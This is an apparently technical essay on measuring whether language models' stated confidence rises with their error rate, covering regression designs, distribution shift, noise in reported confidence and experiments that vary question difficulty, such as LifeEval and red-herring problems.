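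Here μ(x) is the prediction and y is the true value. If this condition holds, the scale ratio is 1. One can check the condition by sorting the predictions by σ, dividing them into bins, and comparing each bin's root mean squared error with the square root of its mean stated variance. Plotting these two values against each other can reveal a bend that a single slope would hide, such as stated uncertainty that tracks errors well up to a high level and then stops rising. A model that gives the same, correct σ for every prediction also passes this check, so Levi and colleagues also report how much σ varies, measured as its standard deviation divided by its mean.

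The scale test alone catches some uninformative uncertainties but misses others. When Pernot replaced the correct uncertainties in one synthetic dataset with small random variations around their average, the variance of the standardised errors was 1.02, very close to the ideal of 1. When he shuffled the correct uncertainties among the predictions, the variance was 54. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) likewise finds that a weather ensemble can be unreliable even when its average spread matches its average error.

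Sorting by stated uncertainty can also miss miscalibration that depends on the type of input. In *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, Pernot (2023) distinguishes calibration at each level of stated uncertainty, which he calls consistency, from calibration for each type of input, which he calls adaptivity. He examined a neural network's predictions of the energies of 13,885 molecules. The average squared standardised error was 0.96, close to the ideal value of 1, but the uncertainties were probably too large for light molecules and slightly too small for heavy ones. The regression needs a variable for subject or period to detect this kind of failure in a language model.

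### Answers that are right or wrong

Most tests of language models mark answers as right or wrong, so there is no size of error to measure. Let $w_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $u_i$ be the stated uncertainty, one minus the stated confidence. The counterpart of the economists' regression is

$$w_i = \alpha + \beta u_i + \varepsilon_i$$

For a calibrated model, α is 0 and β is 1. This version uses no logarithms, because models often state 100% confidence, which makes $u_i$ zero.

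To test what happens when the setting changes, add a shift indicator $s_i$, which is 1 for questions from the new setting and 0 for the others:

$$w_i = \alpha + \beta u_i + \gamma s_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The coefficient γ is the part of the rise in the error rate that the model's stated uncertainty does not account for.

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% while average confidence falls from 80% to 78%. The error rate has risen by 20 points and stated uncertainty by 2 points. With β fixed at 1, γ is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. The slope of uncertainty on error between the two settings is 0.02/0.20 = 0.1, which means stated uncertainty rose by a tenth as much as error. With 1,000 independent questions in each setting, the standard error of γ is about 0.02, so a γ of 0.18 would be easy to detect.

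Fixing β at 1 takes the stated confidence at face value, as a new user would. Estimating β from the data credits the model with a signal that an experienced user could learn to read. If errors within each setting rise by three points for every point of stated uncertainty, the drop from 80% to 78% signals six extra points of error, and γ is 0.14. Both figures are worth reporting.

A shift can also weaken the link between confidence and correctness within the new setting. Adding the product of $s_i$ and $u_i$ to the regression lets β differ between the settings. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) fits a model of this kind to people's judgments about cell types, with terms for the experimental condition, the phase of the experiment and their interactions with the judgment.

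That study uses log odds instead of plain probabilities. So does the test that medical statisticians prefer, which goes back to the statistician David Cox:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{correct}_i) = a + b\,\mathrm{logit}(c_i), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $c_i$ is the stated confidence. The targets are 0 for a and 1 for b. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, explain that a slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 that they are too moderate. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) applies the same slope to prices in prediction markets.

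Sources disagree about what the sign of the intercept means. Van Calster and colleagues take a negative value to mean that the predictions are too high, whereas *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) takes a positive value to mean overconfidence. The formula shows that Van Calster and colleagues are right. When b is 1 and a is negative, the true odds of being correct are lower than the stated odds, so the model is overconfident.

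Their clinical example is a case of shift. Researchers developed a model for coronary artery disease on 5,677 patients at 18 centres, 31% of whom had the disease, and then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had it. The calibration intercept was −1.04 and the slope was 0.63, so the predicted risks were too high overall and too extreme, even though the disease was more common in Innsbruck.

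Cox's test is hard to apply to a language model that often states 100% confidence, because the log odds of 100% are infinite. The tester has to replace 100% with a lower number, and the slope depends heavily on this arbitrary choice, since the log odds are 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. The linear regression doesn't have this problem.

Van Calster and colleagues also cite a suggestion that drawing a full calibration curve requires at least 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it. By that standard, a language model that gets 90% of its answers right would have to be tested on about 2,000 questions to produce 200 wrong answers.

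### Two slopes and two kinds of failure

A slope of error on uncertainty equal to 1 does not mean that stated uncertainty rises as much as the errors do. Suppose the logarithm of the true error scale is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, A and B. A might be how obscure the subject is, and B how much the facts have changed since training. A model that has information only about A does best to state A plus a constant, which allows for the average effect of B. Regressing the log error on this statement gives

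$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A+B+\ln|z|,\;A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)} = 1$$

because B and ln|z| are unrelated to A. Regressing the stated uncertainty on the true log error scale gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\;A+B)}{\mathrm{Var}(A+B)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

So the model reports everything it can know correctly, and its stated uncertainty still rises only half as fast as the true error scale.

Another model might have information about both parts but state only half of every difference in log uncertainty. Regressing its uncertainty on its error also gives a slope of 0.5, but regressing its error on its uncertainty gives a slope of 2. The table also includes a model whose reports contain random noise with the same variance as the true log error scale, and one that always states the same uncertainty.

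| Model | Slope of error on uncertainty | Slope of uncertainty on error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information, correct report | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the information, correct report | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full information, differences halved | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Full information, noisy report | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Same uncertainty every time | Undefined | 0 | Undefined |

The product of the two slopes is the squared correlation between the stated and true log error scales. It measures how informative the stated scale is about the true one, whatever units the model seems to use.

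Missing information and bad reporting therefore need different remedies. A fixed formula that doubles differences in log uncertainty fully corrects the model that halves them. The model that lacks half the information needs some sign that the facts have changed, for example from a search engine, because no formula applied to its stated number can help.

In the earlier example, where confidence fell only from 80% to 78%, the model may have had no sign that the questions were harder, or it may have had one and barely lowered its stated confidence. A β well above 1 within each setting would point to the second explanation, compressed reporting.

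Single errors are too noisy for measuring the slope of uncertainty on error, so researchers can average the log errors of a group of questions with the same difficulty. The noise left in the average still flattens the slope. If the log error scale has a standard deviation of 0.5 between groups, this noise would halve the slope with five questions per group, reduce it by a fifth with 20, and reduce it by about 5% with 100.

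### Noise in the stated number

Luck in the errors leaves the slope of error on uncertainty unbiased, but noise in stated uncertainty flattens it. If the statement is the correct log uncertainty plus random noise, the slope becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

Equal variances give 0.5, the figure for the noisy reporter in the table. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, demonstrated the effect on 200,000 synthetic weather forecasts constructed to be perfectly reliable. With 250 runs in each ensemble, error rose close to one-for-one with spread, but with 11 runs it rose much more slowly. The cases with the largest measured spread include many where the spread is large by chance, so their errors are smaller than the spread implies. The same thing happens to probabilities,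 so it can distort both the numerical and the right-or-wrong version of the test.

Spaeth and Roberts leave the data alone and change the benchmark. They estimate the noise from the differences between runs, work out the slope that a perfect forecaster would show with that much noise, and compare the observed slope with it. The outcomes play no part in this calculation. For a language model, one can ask each question K times and use the variance of the replies to the same question as the estimate of the noise. If u is the stated uncertainty, or its logarithm for numerical answers, the benchmark for the average of the K replies is

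$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})/K}{\mathrm{Var}(\bar{u})}$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average reply to each question and its variance is taken over questions. If the noise and the true differences have equal variance, averaging five replies raises the expected slope from 0.5 to 0.83.

Noise differs greatly between models. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict how 340 people would answer two survey questions, ten times per person. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variance due to real differences between cases, was 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini on the two questions, and 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models were predicting survey answers, not stating their confidence, but if stated uncertainty had a reliability of 0.60, a model whose uncertainty was otherwise perfect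 would show a slope of 0.60 instead of 1.

Repeating an identical prompt doesn't capture the noise that comes from wording. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models from 2024 for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between the formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering scores better than passing on average when the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds. Yet the models passed 27% of the time when they had stated 90% confidence or more. Differences this large suggest that the formats don't measure the same thing, so averaging over them would not solve the problem.

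*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that even switching between equivalent prompts changed stated confidence enough to alter decisions based on a threshold. It is therefore sensible to vary the prompt's wording between repeats but keep the response format fixed.

Whether to correct for the noise depends on the purpose. A user normally sees one reply to one wording, so the flattened slope describes what the user gets. The corrected benchmark is for finding out why the slope is low. If noise explains most of the gap, showing the user an average of several replies would help.

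### Round numbers and the ceiling at 100%

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible confidence values from 0 to 100, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95%, and was right 85% of the time when it did.

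Rounding to the nearest five points adds little noise. The larger problem is the ceiling, where questions of differing difficulty all receive the same high confidence. The slope estimate then depends on the minority of answers with lower confidence, which makes it imprecise. In the regression for right-or-wrong answers with an error rate of 20%, estimating β with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 independent questions if stated uncertainty has a standard deviation of 20 points, and about 6,400 if the standard deviation is 5 points. A test with a few hundred questions can easily fail to find a relation when confidence is that bunched, and that failure would not be evidence that the slope is 0.

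Changing the scale helps somewhat. Dai and Wang found that confidence separated right from wrong answers better, relative to the models' performance on the task, when they asked for a number between 0 and 20. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not help, because the models stayed near the top. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that confidences bunched much more heavily on a coarser scale, from 0 to 9, but remained about as useful for setting aside doubtful answers. Researchers need to use the same scale in both settings, or γ will mix the effects of the shift and the scale.

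Tied values also complicate binning, because a bin boundary that falls inside a group of ties arbitrarily separates cases with the same uncertainty. The uncertainties in Pernot's molecular dataset took only 138 distinct values. He recommends at least 100 cases per bin and bootstrap confidence intervals, which are computed by resampling the data many times. For a language model that uses 20 distinct values, the simplest solution is to give each common value its own bin.

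### Questions that fail together and models that change

The sample sizes above assume independent questions. Ten questions about the same tax rule are not independent, because a model that has the rule wrong may miss all of them. If each group contains m questions and errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an estimated error rate grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten questions per group and a correlation of 0.2 within groups, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 2.8, so 1,400 questions carry as much information as 500 independent ones. Clustered standard errors account for this by treating each group as a unit, but they are unreliable when there are only a handful of groups, however many questions each contains.

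Repeated answers to the same question belong in one cluster. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that such answers often contain the same mistake. Asking a question ten times therefore measures the model's stated uncertainty better but adds little evidence about its error rate.

A model can also change during the study. If the provider replaces it in the same week as the facts change, γ includes both effects. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists silent updates among the reasons the same prompt gives different results over time. It recommends using the programming interface, which lets researchers select an exact version of the model, and repeating the measurement even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the replies.

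Marking errors cause a similar problem if they are more common in one setting. When Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatically marked answers, they found five marking errors, all of them correct mathematical answers that the program had rejected because of their format. If harder questions have longer answers with more ways to write them, such marking errors would be more common there and would look like mistakes by the model that were not reflected in its stated confidence.

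### A design for a deployed system

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions about tax and state benefits. The tax rules change on 1 January, while the benefit rules stay the same. The company wants to know whether the assistant becomes less confident about tax as its errors increase.

In the weeks before and after the change, the company draws a random sample of real questions on each subject. It asks the assistant each question five times in fresh conversations, varying the wording but keeping the confidence scale fixed. One reply, chosen at random, represents what a user would have seen, and the variation among all five measures the noise. Graders mark the answers against the rules in force that week, without seeing the stated confidence. They also count refusals, because an assistant that declines the hardest questions after the change will seem more accurate than it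 is.

The company also asks the model the same set of questions every week, all with correct answers that never change. A jump in the confidence or accuracy of the model's answers suggests a change in the model, its instructions or its search tool, even if the provider hasn't announced one.

With β fixed at 1, the regression for question i on subject g in week t is

$$w_i - u_i = a_g + \tau_t + \gamma s_i + \varepsilon_i$$

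The left side is the outcome minus the stated uncertainty. The subject effect $a_g$ absorbs the usual gap between error and uncertainty on each subject. The week effect $\tau_t$ absorbs whatever affects both subjects equally, including most of the effect of a general update to the model. The shift indicator $s_i$ is 1 only for tax questions after 1 January. Without the benefit questions, the company couldn't separate the effect of the new tax rules from that of anything else that happened in January.

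The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Subject | Error rate, before and after | Stated uncertainty, before and after | Rise in unannounced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 20%, 40% | 20%, 22% | 18 points |
| Benefits | 15%, 17% | 15%, 16% | 1 point |

Here γ is 17 points. With 500 questions on each subject in each period, its standard error is about 4 points if the questions are independent, and about 6 if they come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each group. The company should cluster the standard errors by the rule each question is about, since the same misunderstanding can recur from week to week.

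If several models answer the same questions, an effect for each question can replace the subject and week effects. The slope of error on uncertainty then shows whether the more confident model tends to have the smaller error on a given question, much like the economists' slope with time effects. With an effect for each model instead, the slope shows whether a given model's errors tend to be smaller when it is more confident, which is more useful to someone who has only one assistant.

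Asking more questions would not fix some weaknesses in this design. An update might improve answers about benefits but not those about tax, and γ would include that difference. Users may also ask harder questions once they hear about a reform, so part of the rise in errors might not come from outdated knowledge. The company can rule out this second problem by asking the assistant the same questions before and after the reform and marking each reply against the rules in force at the time. It would still need to repeat the comparison over several reforms to learn how the assistant's confidence usually responds.

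## Experiments that set the difficulty of the question

Researchers can change how hard a question is for a language model by narrowing the margin within which a guess must fall, inserting a misleading passage, withholding evidence or changing the wording. They can then compare the change in confidence with the change in the error rate. Some of these experiments record a difficulty rating or a token probability instead of stated confidence. Those measures are weaker evidence about the confidence a user sees.

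### Guessing the age of death

In LifeEval, Michael and colleagues ask models to guess a person's age at death, given the person's sex and an age they have already reached. The models also state their confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The 808 questions differ only in sex, age and margin.

US life tables supply the true probability for every guess. For a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, a guess of $k$ is within $r$ years with probability

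$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

where $S_i(a,s)$ is the probability of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, and $q_i(s)$ is the probability that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. Each single answer therefore has a known error rate, $1 - p$, to compare with the stated uncertainty.

Michael and colleagues also work out the best possible guess for each question. They define a question's difficulty as one minus the probability that this guess falls within the margin, so if the best guess has a 20% chance of success, the difficulty is 0.8. Over the whole test, the best guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time.

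With the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. With the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. This pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones is called the hard-easy effect. Between the two margins, confidence rose by 46 points while accuracy rose by 82, which gives a slope of uncertainty on error of 0.56.

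### Reading the hard-easy coefficient as a slope

Michael and colleagues regress overconfidence on difficulty for each of the eleven models, all from 2024 and 2025, and use the coefficient, $h$, to measure the hard-easy effect. An $h$ of 0 means the model is equally overconfident at every level of difficulty, and an $h$ of 1 means each extra point of difficulty adds a point of overconfidence.

The coefficient can be turned into the slope of uncertainty on error. Since overconfidence equals the error rate minus the stated uncertainty,

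$$h = b_e - b_u$$

where $b_e$ is the slope of the error rate on difficulty and $b_u$ is the slope of stated uncertainty on difficulty. If a model's guesses are as good as the best possible ones, or worse by a constant amount, its error rate rises point for point with difficulty and $b_e$ is 1. The slope of uncertainty on error is then $1 - h$.

The assumption looks reasonable for ten of the eleven models, whose guesses were on average only two to four points less likely to succeed than the best ones. Llama-3.1-8B's average shortfall was eight points. It was probably larger on the easier questions, because with a one-year margin even the best guess seldom succeeds, so a worse guess can't fall far below it. In that case $b_e$ is below 1, and the exact slope, $1 - h/b_e$, is lower than $1 - h$. If $b_e$ were 0.9, for example, the slope for Llama-3.1-8B would be −0.05 instead of 0.06.

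| Model | Type | Mean true probability | Mean confidence | $h$ | $1 - h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.053 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.092 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.180 | 0.82 |
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.189 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.192 | 0.81 |
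| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.327 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.604 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.782 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.874 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.941 | 0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.996 | 0.00 |

Claude Haiku 3 stated about the same confidence however hard the question was. Average overconfidence is a poor guide to how well a model's stated confidence tracks its error. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were both about ten points overconfident, but Flash's stated uncertainty rose by 0.81 points for each point of error, while DeepSeek-V3's rose by only 0.22.

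The average coefficient was 0.168 for the reasoning models (a slope of 0.83) and 0.732 for the chat models (a slope of 0.27). The two groups differ in more than reasoning, since the chat group includes older and smaller models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are more closely matched, because DeepSeek built R1 by training the base version of V3 to reason. The slope was 0.22 for V3 and 0.95 for R1.

The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. The product of the two slopes equals the squared correlation, so the slope of error on uncertainty for the reasoning models is about 0.94² / 0.83 = 1.06. This figure is rough because it combines averages over five models. It suggests that on these questions a user could take differences in the reasoning models' stated confidence almost at face value.

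The life tables are public, and some models had clearly memorised parts of them. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 look for specific table values in the reasoning of every reply. It found strong evidence of memorisation in more than 70% of the replies by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of GPT-o3's, but in none by GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3. When Michael and colleagues kept only replies with no sign of memorisation, DeepSeek-R1's coefficient stayed at 0.053 and GPT-o3's rose to 0.412, but those figures rest on only 45 and 36 questions. The result for Claude Sonnet 3.7 is more informative because it rests on 692 replies with no sign of memorisation. The model's coefficient on those replies was 0.177, almost the same as before. Recalling the table may help, but a model can adjust its confidence to these questions without it.

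### Is the effect only regression to the mean?

Psychologists have long suspected that the hard-easy effect in people is a statistical artefact. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on every question and always states 80%. If a researcher sorts the questions into topics of ten, the model will by chance get all ten right on some topics and only six right on others. The topics with six right answers will look hard and the model will seem 20 points overconfident on them, while those with ten will look easy and it will seem 20 points underconfident, even though all the topics are equally hard.

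This can't happen on LifeEval, because the difficulty comes from the life tables and not from the models' answers. Michael and colleagues still attribute the effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. But random noise in the stated number averages out at each level of difficulty, so it doesn't change how steeply average confidence falls as questions get harder. The ends of the scale are a partial exception, since a model whose true probability is 10% has more room to err upwards than downwards. That could explain some of the excess confidence with the one-year margin, although the errors would have to be very large to produce an average of 34%.

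A better objection is that a model with only partial information about difficulty will show a low slope even if its stated confidence reflects all the information it has. This objection is reasonable for a trivia test but much weaker for LifeEval, where the prompt gives the sex, the age and the margin. Even a rough idea of how widely ages at death vary is enough to infer that a one-year margin will usually be too narrow. On the same prompts, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made most of the needed adjustment in confidence. The low slopes of the older chat models therefore look like a failure to use information they had.

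LifeEval is an unusually favourable test in this respect because its questions are hard due to chance, and the prompt makes the difficulty plain. When a model makes a mistake because it doesn't know something, the question usually doesn't indicate that it is hard.

### Harder tests of knowledge and logic

Michael and colleagues gave the same models five other sets of questions. SciQ covers school science, SAT-EN tests reading comprehension, BoolQ consists of true-or-false trivia, and LSAT-AR contains logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. In HaluEval, the model sees an answer presented as its own and states the probability that it is correct. About half of these answers are false. Averaged over the eleven models, the results were:

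| Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| HaluEval | 52% | 69% | +17 points |

Accuracy fell by 38 points from SciQ to the logic puzzles, while confidence fell by seven. The subject and format changed along with the difficulty, so this is a rough measure of the slope, but it is far below the reasoning models' slope on LifeEval.

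The averages for the logic puzzles combine two very different groups of models. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3 and the two Gemini models got at least 95% right. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right but stated 78% confidence on average. GPT-4o, for example, got 36% right with a mean confidence of 86%. These figures come from only 86 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues dropped every question on which any model gave an unusable reply.

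A model that did well on one task didn't always do well on another. Claude Sonnet 4 had a slope of 0.67 on LifeEval, but on HaluEval its stated confidence averaged 96%, while 52% of the answers were true. GPT-o3's confidence in the same answers averaged 54%.

Two other sources report a similar pattern. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues in which larger models were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, while smaller models were overconfident throughout. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had twelve models assess tasks in several ways, including how much effort a task would take, and converted each assessment into an estimated chance of success. For all twelve models, the effort-based estimate minus accuracy was higher on hard tasks than on standard ones, by an average of 13 points.

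### An irrelevant passage

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) made questions harder in a way that is difficult to notice. He wrote sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems and added a red herring to a copy of each. The red herring is a passage, typically 37 words long, that looks relevant but doesn't change the correct answer. Thirty-eight models answered both versions, with and without a request for an explanation, five times each. Another model marked the answers against worked solutions.

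The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 59%. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default lost 11 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 14, a difference well within the margin of error.

In separate conversations, the models rated the difficulty of each version from 1 to 10 without solving it. On average, they rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier, although noticing the trap should have raised the ratings. The standard error is 0.10, so the 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.38 to +0.02 and just includes zero.

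The paper's data therefore don't fully support its title. The models never stated their confidence, and a rating of difficulty is not a probability, so the experiment can't measure how much uncertainty changes as error grows. A judgment made before attempting a problem may also differ from confidence in a finished answer.

Even so, the interval is narrow enough to show that the ratings did not rise enough to reflect the drop in accuracy. On the problems without a red herring, accuracy was 68% where models gave ratings of 4.2 to 6.5 and 38% where they gave 7.6 to 9.5. Accuracy therefore fell by about 30 percentage points as ratings rose by roughly three points. At that rough rate, a 12-percentage-point drop in accuracy should have raised the rating by more than one point.

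The ratings predicted accuracy poorly even on the clean problems, with a correlation of only −0.19. The red herring also lowered accuracy most on problems that models rated as easy, by 18 points in the quarter with the lowest ratings compared with 6 in the quarter with the highest. Part of that difference arises because models never solved 42% of the highest-rated problems even without the red herring, so their accuracy on those problems couldn't fall. When Akimitsu excluded problems that a model solved less than half the time, the relation between the rating and the drop in accuracy was half as strong.

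Asking each question several times would not have exposed the errors either. Models with no reasoning mode gave slightly more consistent answers over the five attempts when the question included a red herring, although they were wrong more often. Models that reason by default became less consistent, but only by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the models ran at temperature zero, which suppresses variation between attempts, so this is a weak test of whether repeating a question exposes errors.

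### Withholding evidence

The same question becomes harder when the model has less evidence. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) tested newer models, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, by varying the evidence they received. Some questions asked for a diagnosis and always included the patient's history, but the examination, scans and laboratory tests could each be included or left out. Others needed three facts, each from a different Wikipedia paragraph. The model answered each question ten times with each selection of evidence, and the share of correct answers was its success rate. It also stated the probability that it could answer correctly with that evidence.

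Li and colleagues then compared pairs of selections for the same question and correlated the change in stated confidence with the change in the success rate. Stated confidence tended to rise and fall with the success rate, but the correlation was weak. It was between 0.25 and 0.41 for Kimi K2.6 on the three sets of questions, between 0.22 and 0.36 for Qwen3.8-27B, and as low as 0.10 for Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model.

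A success rate estimated from only ten answers is noisy, which would lower the correlation even for a perfect model. The noise can't explain the whole result, because models that Li and colleagues trained for this purpose reached correlations of 0.39 to 0.72 on the same questions.

Li and colleagues asked the models to choose between answering and seeking more information, and used the token probability of choosing to answer as a measure of confidence. On questions where each fact leads to the next, this probability rose with every paragraph. With the first two of the three facts, it reached 0.71, although the model's success rate was only 0.06. The model seems to have responded to the amount of relevant material, whether or not it was enough to answer the question.

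One of the medical cases concerns a two-day-old boy who vomits bile and has not passed stool. The correct diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. From the history alone, Qwen3.5-9B was right in two of ten attempts, and its confidence, measured as its probability of choosing to answer, was 0.96. Adding a biopsy that settled the diagnosis raised its success rate by 80 percentage points, to 100%, but raised its confidence by only four points, to 1.00.

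### Rewording the question

Rewording leaves the task unchanged, so a model that understood the question would do equally well on every version. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three sets of mathematics and general knowledge questions. A language model produced about 20 rewordings of each problem, and another discarded those that would change the answer. In one example, Phi-4 correctly added up the thickness of four books on a shelf, but replied that it didn't have enough information when a rewording split the problem into a series of smaller questions.

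Phi-4 solved 93% of the school mathematics problems in their original wording, but only 38% in every wording. Requiring success on every rewording is a harsh standard, and part of the drop comes from instability in the answers. Even adding blank space made 12% of the models' right answers wrong, and splitting a problem into smaller questions made 49% wrong.

Thakur and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the original answer. After rewording, 38.1% of the right answers with low confidence became wrong, compared with 18.5% of those with high confidence. Confidence in the original answer therefore gives some indication of how robust that answer is. Thakur and colleagues didn't measure confidence on the rewordings, so we can't tell from their results whether it fell when the answers became wrong.

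*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) measured models' confidence on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, before and after replacing the everyday names with placeholders. "Smoking" became $X_1$ and "cancer" became $X_2$, while the numbers and logic stayed the same. On questions about the effect of an intervention, the accuracy of five small open models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. Their token probabilities also fell, by two to five times as much on answers that became wrong as on answers that stayed right. For Qwen2.5-14B, the drops were 13.5 and 2.5 points respectively. Confidence thus moved in the right direction, although accuracy on these questions was never far above the 50% expected from guessing.

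Other results suggest that ordinary paraphrases barely affect the probabilities. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tested paraphrases in 24 scenarios, twice each, and the model's probabilities stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% and 100% of cases. Reordering the evidence, which should make no difference, moved them more. Stable probabilities are desirable if accuracy is also stable, but if a paraphrase makes the answer wrong, an unchanged probability gives the user no warning.

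Instability in a model's answers when a problem is reworded can be a useful signal. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) had models answer seven rewordings of each of 1,000 competition mathematics problems and counted how often pairs of answers disagreed. Qwen3-8B correctly answered E to the original version of one problem about complex numbers. On the seven rewordings, it chose E twice and A three times, and gave no usable answer to the other two. Four of the 21 pairs agreed, giving an inconsistency of 17/21, or 0.81. Three-quarters of the models in the study got that problem wrong.

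Across all the problems, the correlation between a model's inconsistency and the share of other models that failed was 0.53 to 0.56. The correlation was only 0.24 to 0.26 for the average uncertainty of the model's token probabilities. Inconsistency indicated difficulty even among problems the model itself had solved. On tests of reading, logic and general knowledge, the models' own reports of uncertainty or difficulty were also related to actual difficulty, but more weakly and less uniformly.

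This measure of difficulty depends on other models' errors, so it doesn't directly show how well a model's inconsistency predicts its own errors. The results do suggest that a model's behaviour contains information about difficulty that its stated confidence only partly conveys. Getting that information takes seven extra answers per question.

### Longer reasoning

If a model reasons for longer and gets more answers right, its confidence should go up. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, varied how much Llama-3.1-8B reasoned on 47 questions with tempting wrong answers. One asks how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-metre wall if it climbs three metres each day and slides back two each night. The answer is eight, because the frog reaches the top on the eighth day and doesn't slide back. The prompts asked for no reasoning, two or three sentences, a step-by-step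 solution or a thorough solution with checks. The model then stated its confidence.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points |
| Thorough, with checks | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points |

Between no reasoning and thorough reasoning, the error rate fell by 28 points and stated uncertainty fell by three, or about 0.11 points of uncertainty per point of error. Confidence was so close to its maximum throughout that it had little room to rise.

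Hiremath and Hiremath conclude that a little reasoning makes calibration worse, but the expected calibration error (ECE) values behind this conclusion can't be right. ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, yet they report an ECE of 0.044 for answers without reasoning, where the gap is 0.493. Judged by the gap, the model was most overconfident when it didn't reason at all. The study is also small, and only 42% of the replies contained a usable answer and confidence. If the model tended to hedge in words when it was unsure, dropping those replies would make it look more confident than it was.

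*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* reports a contrary result from Lacombe and colleagues, who found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident because accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high.

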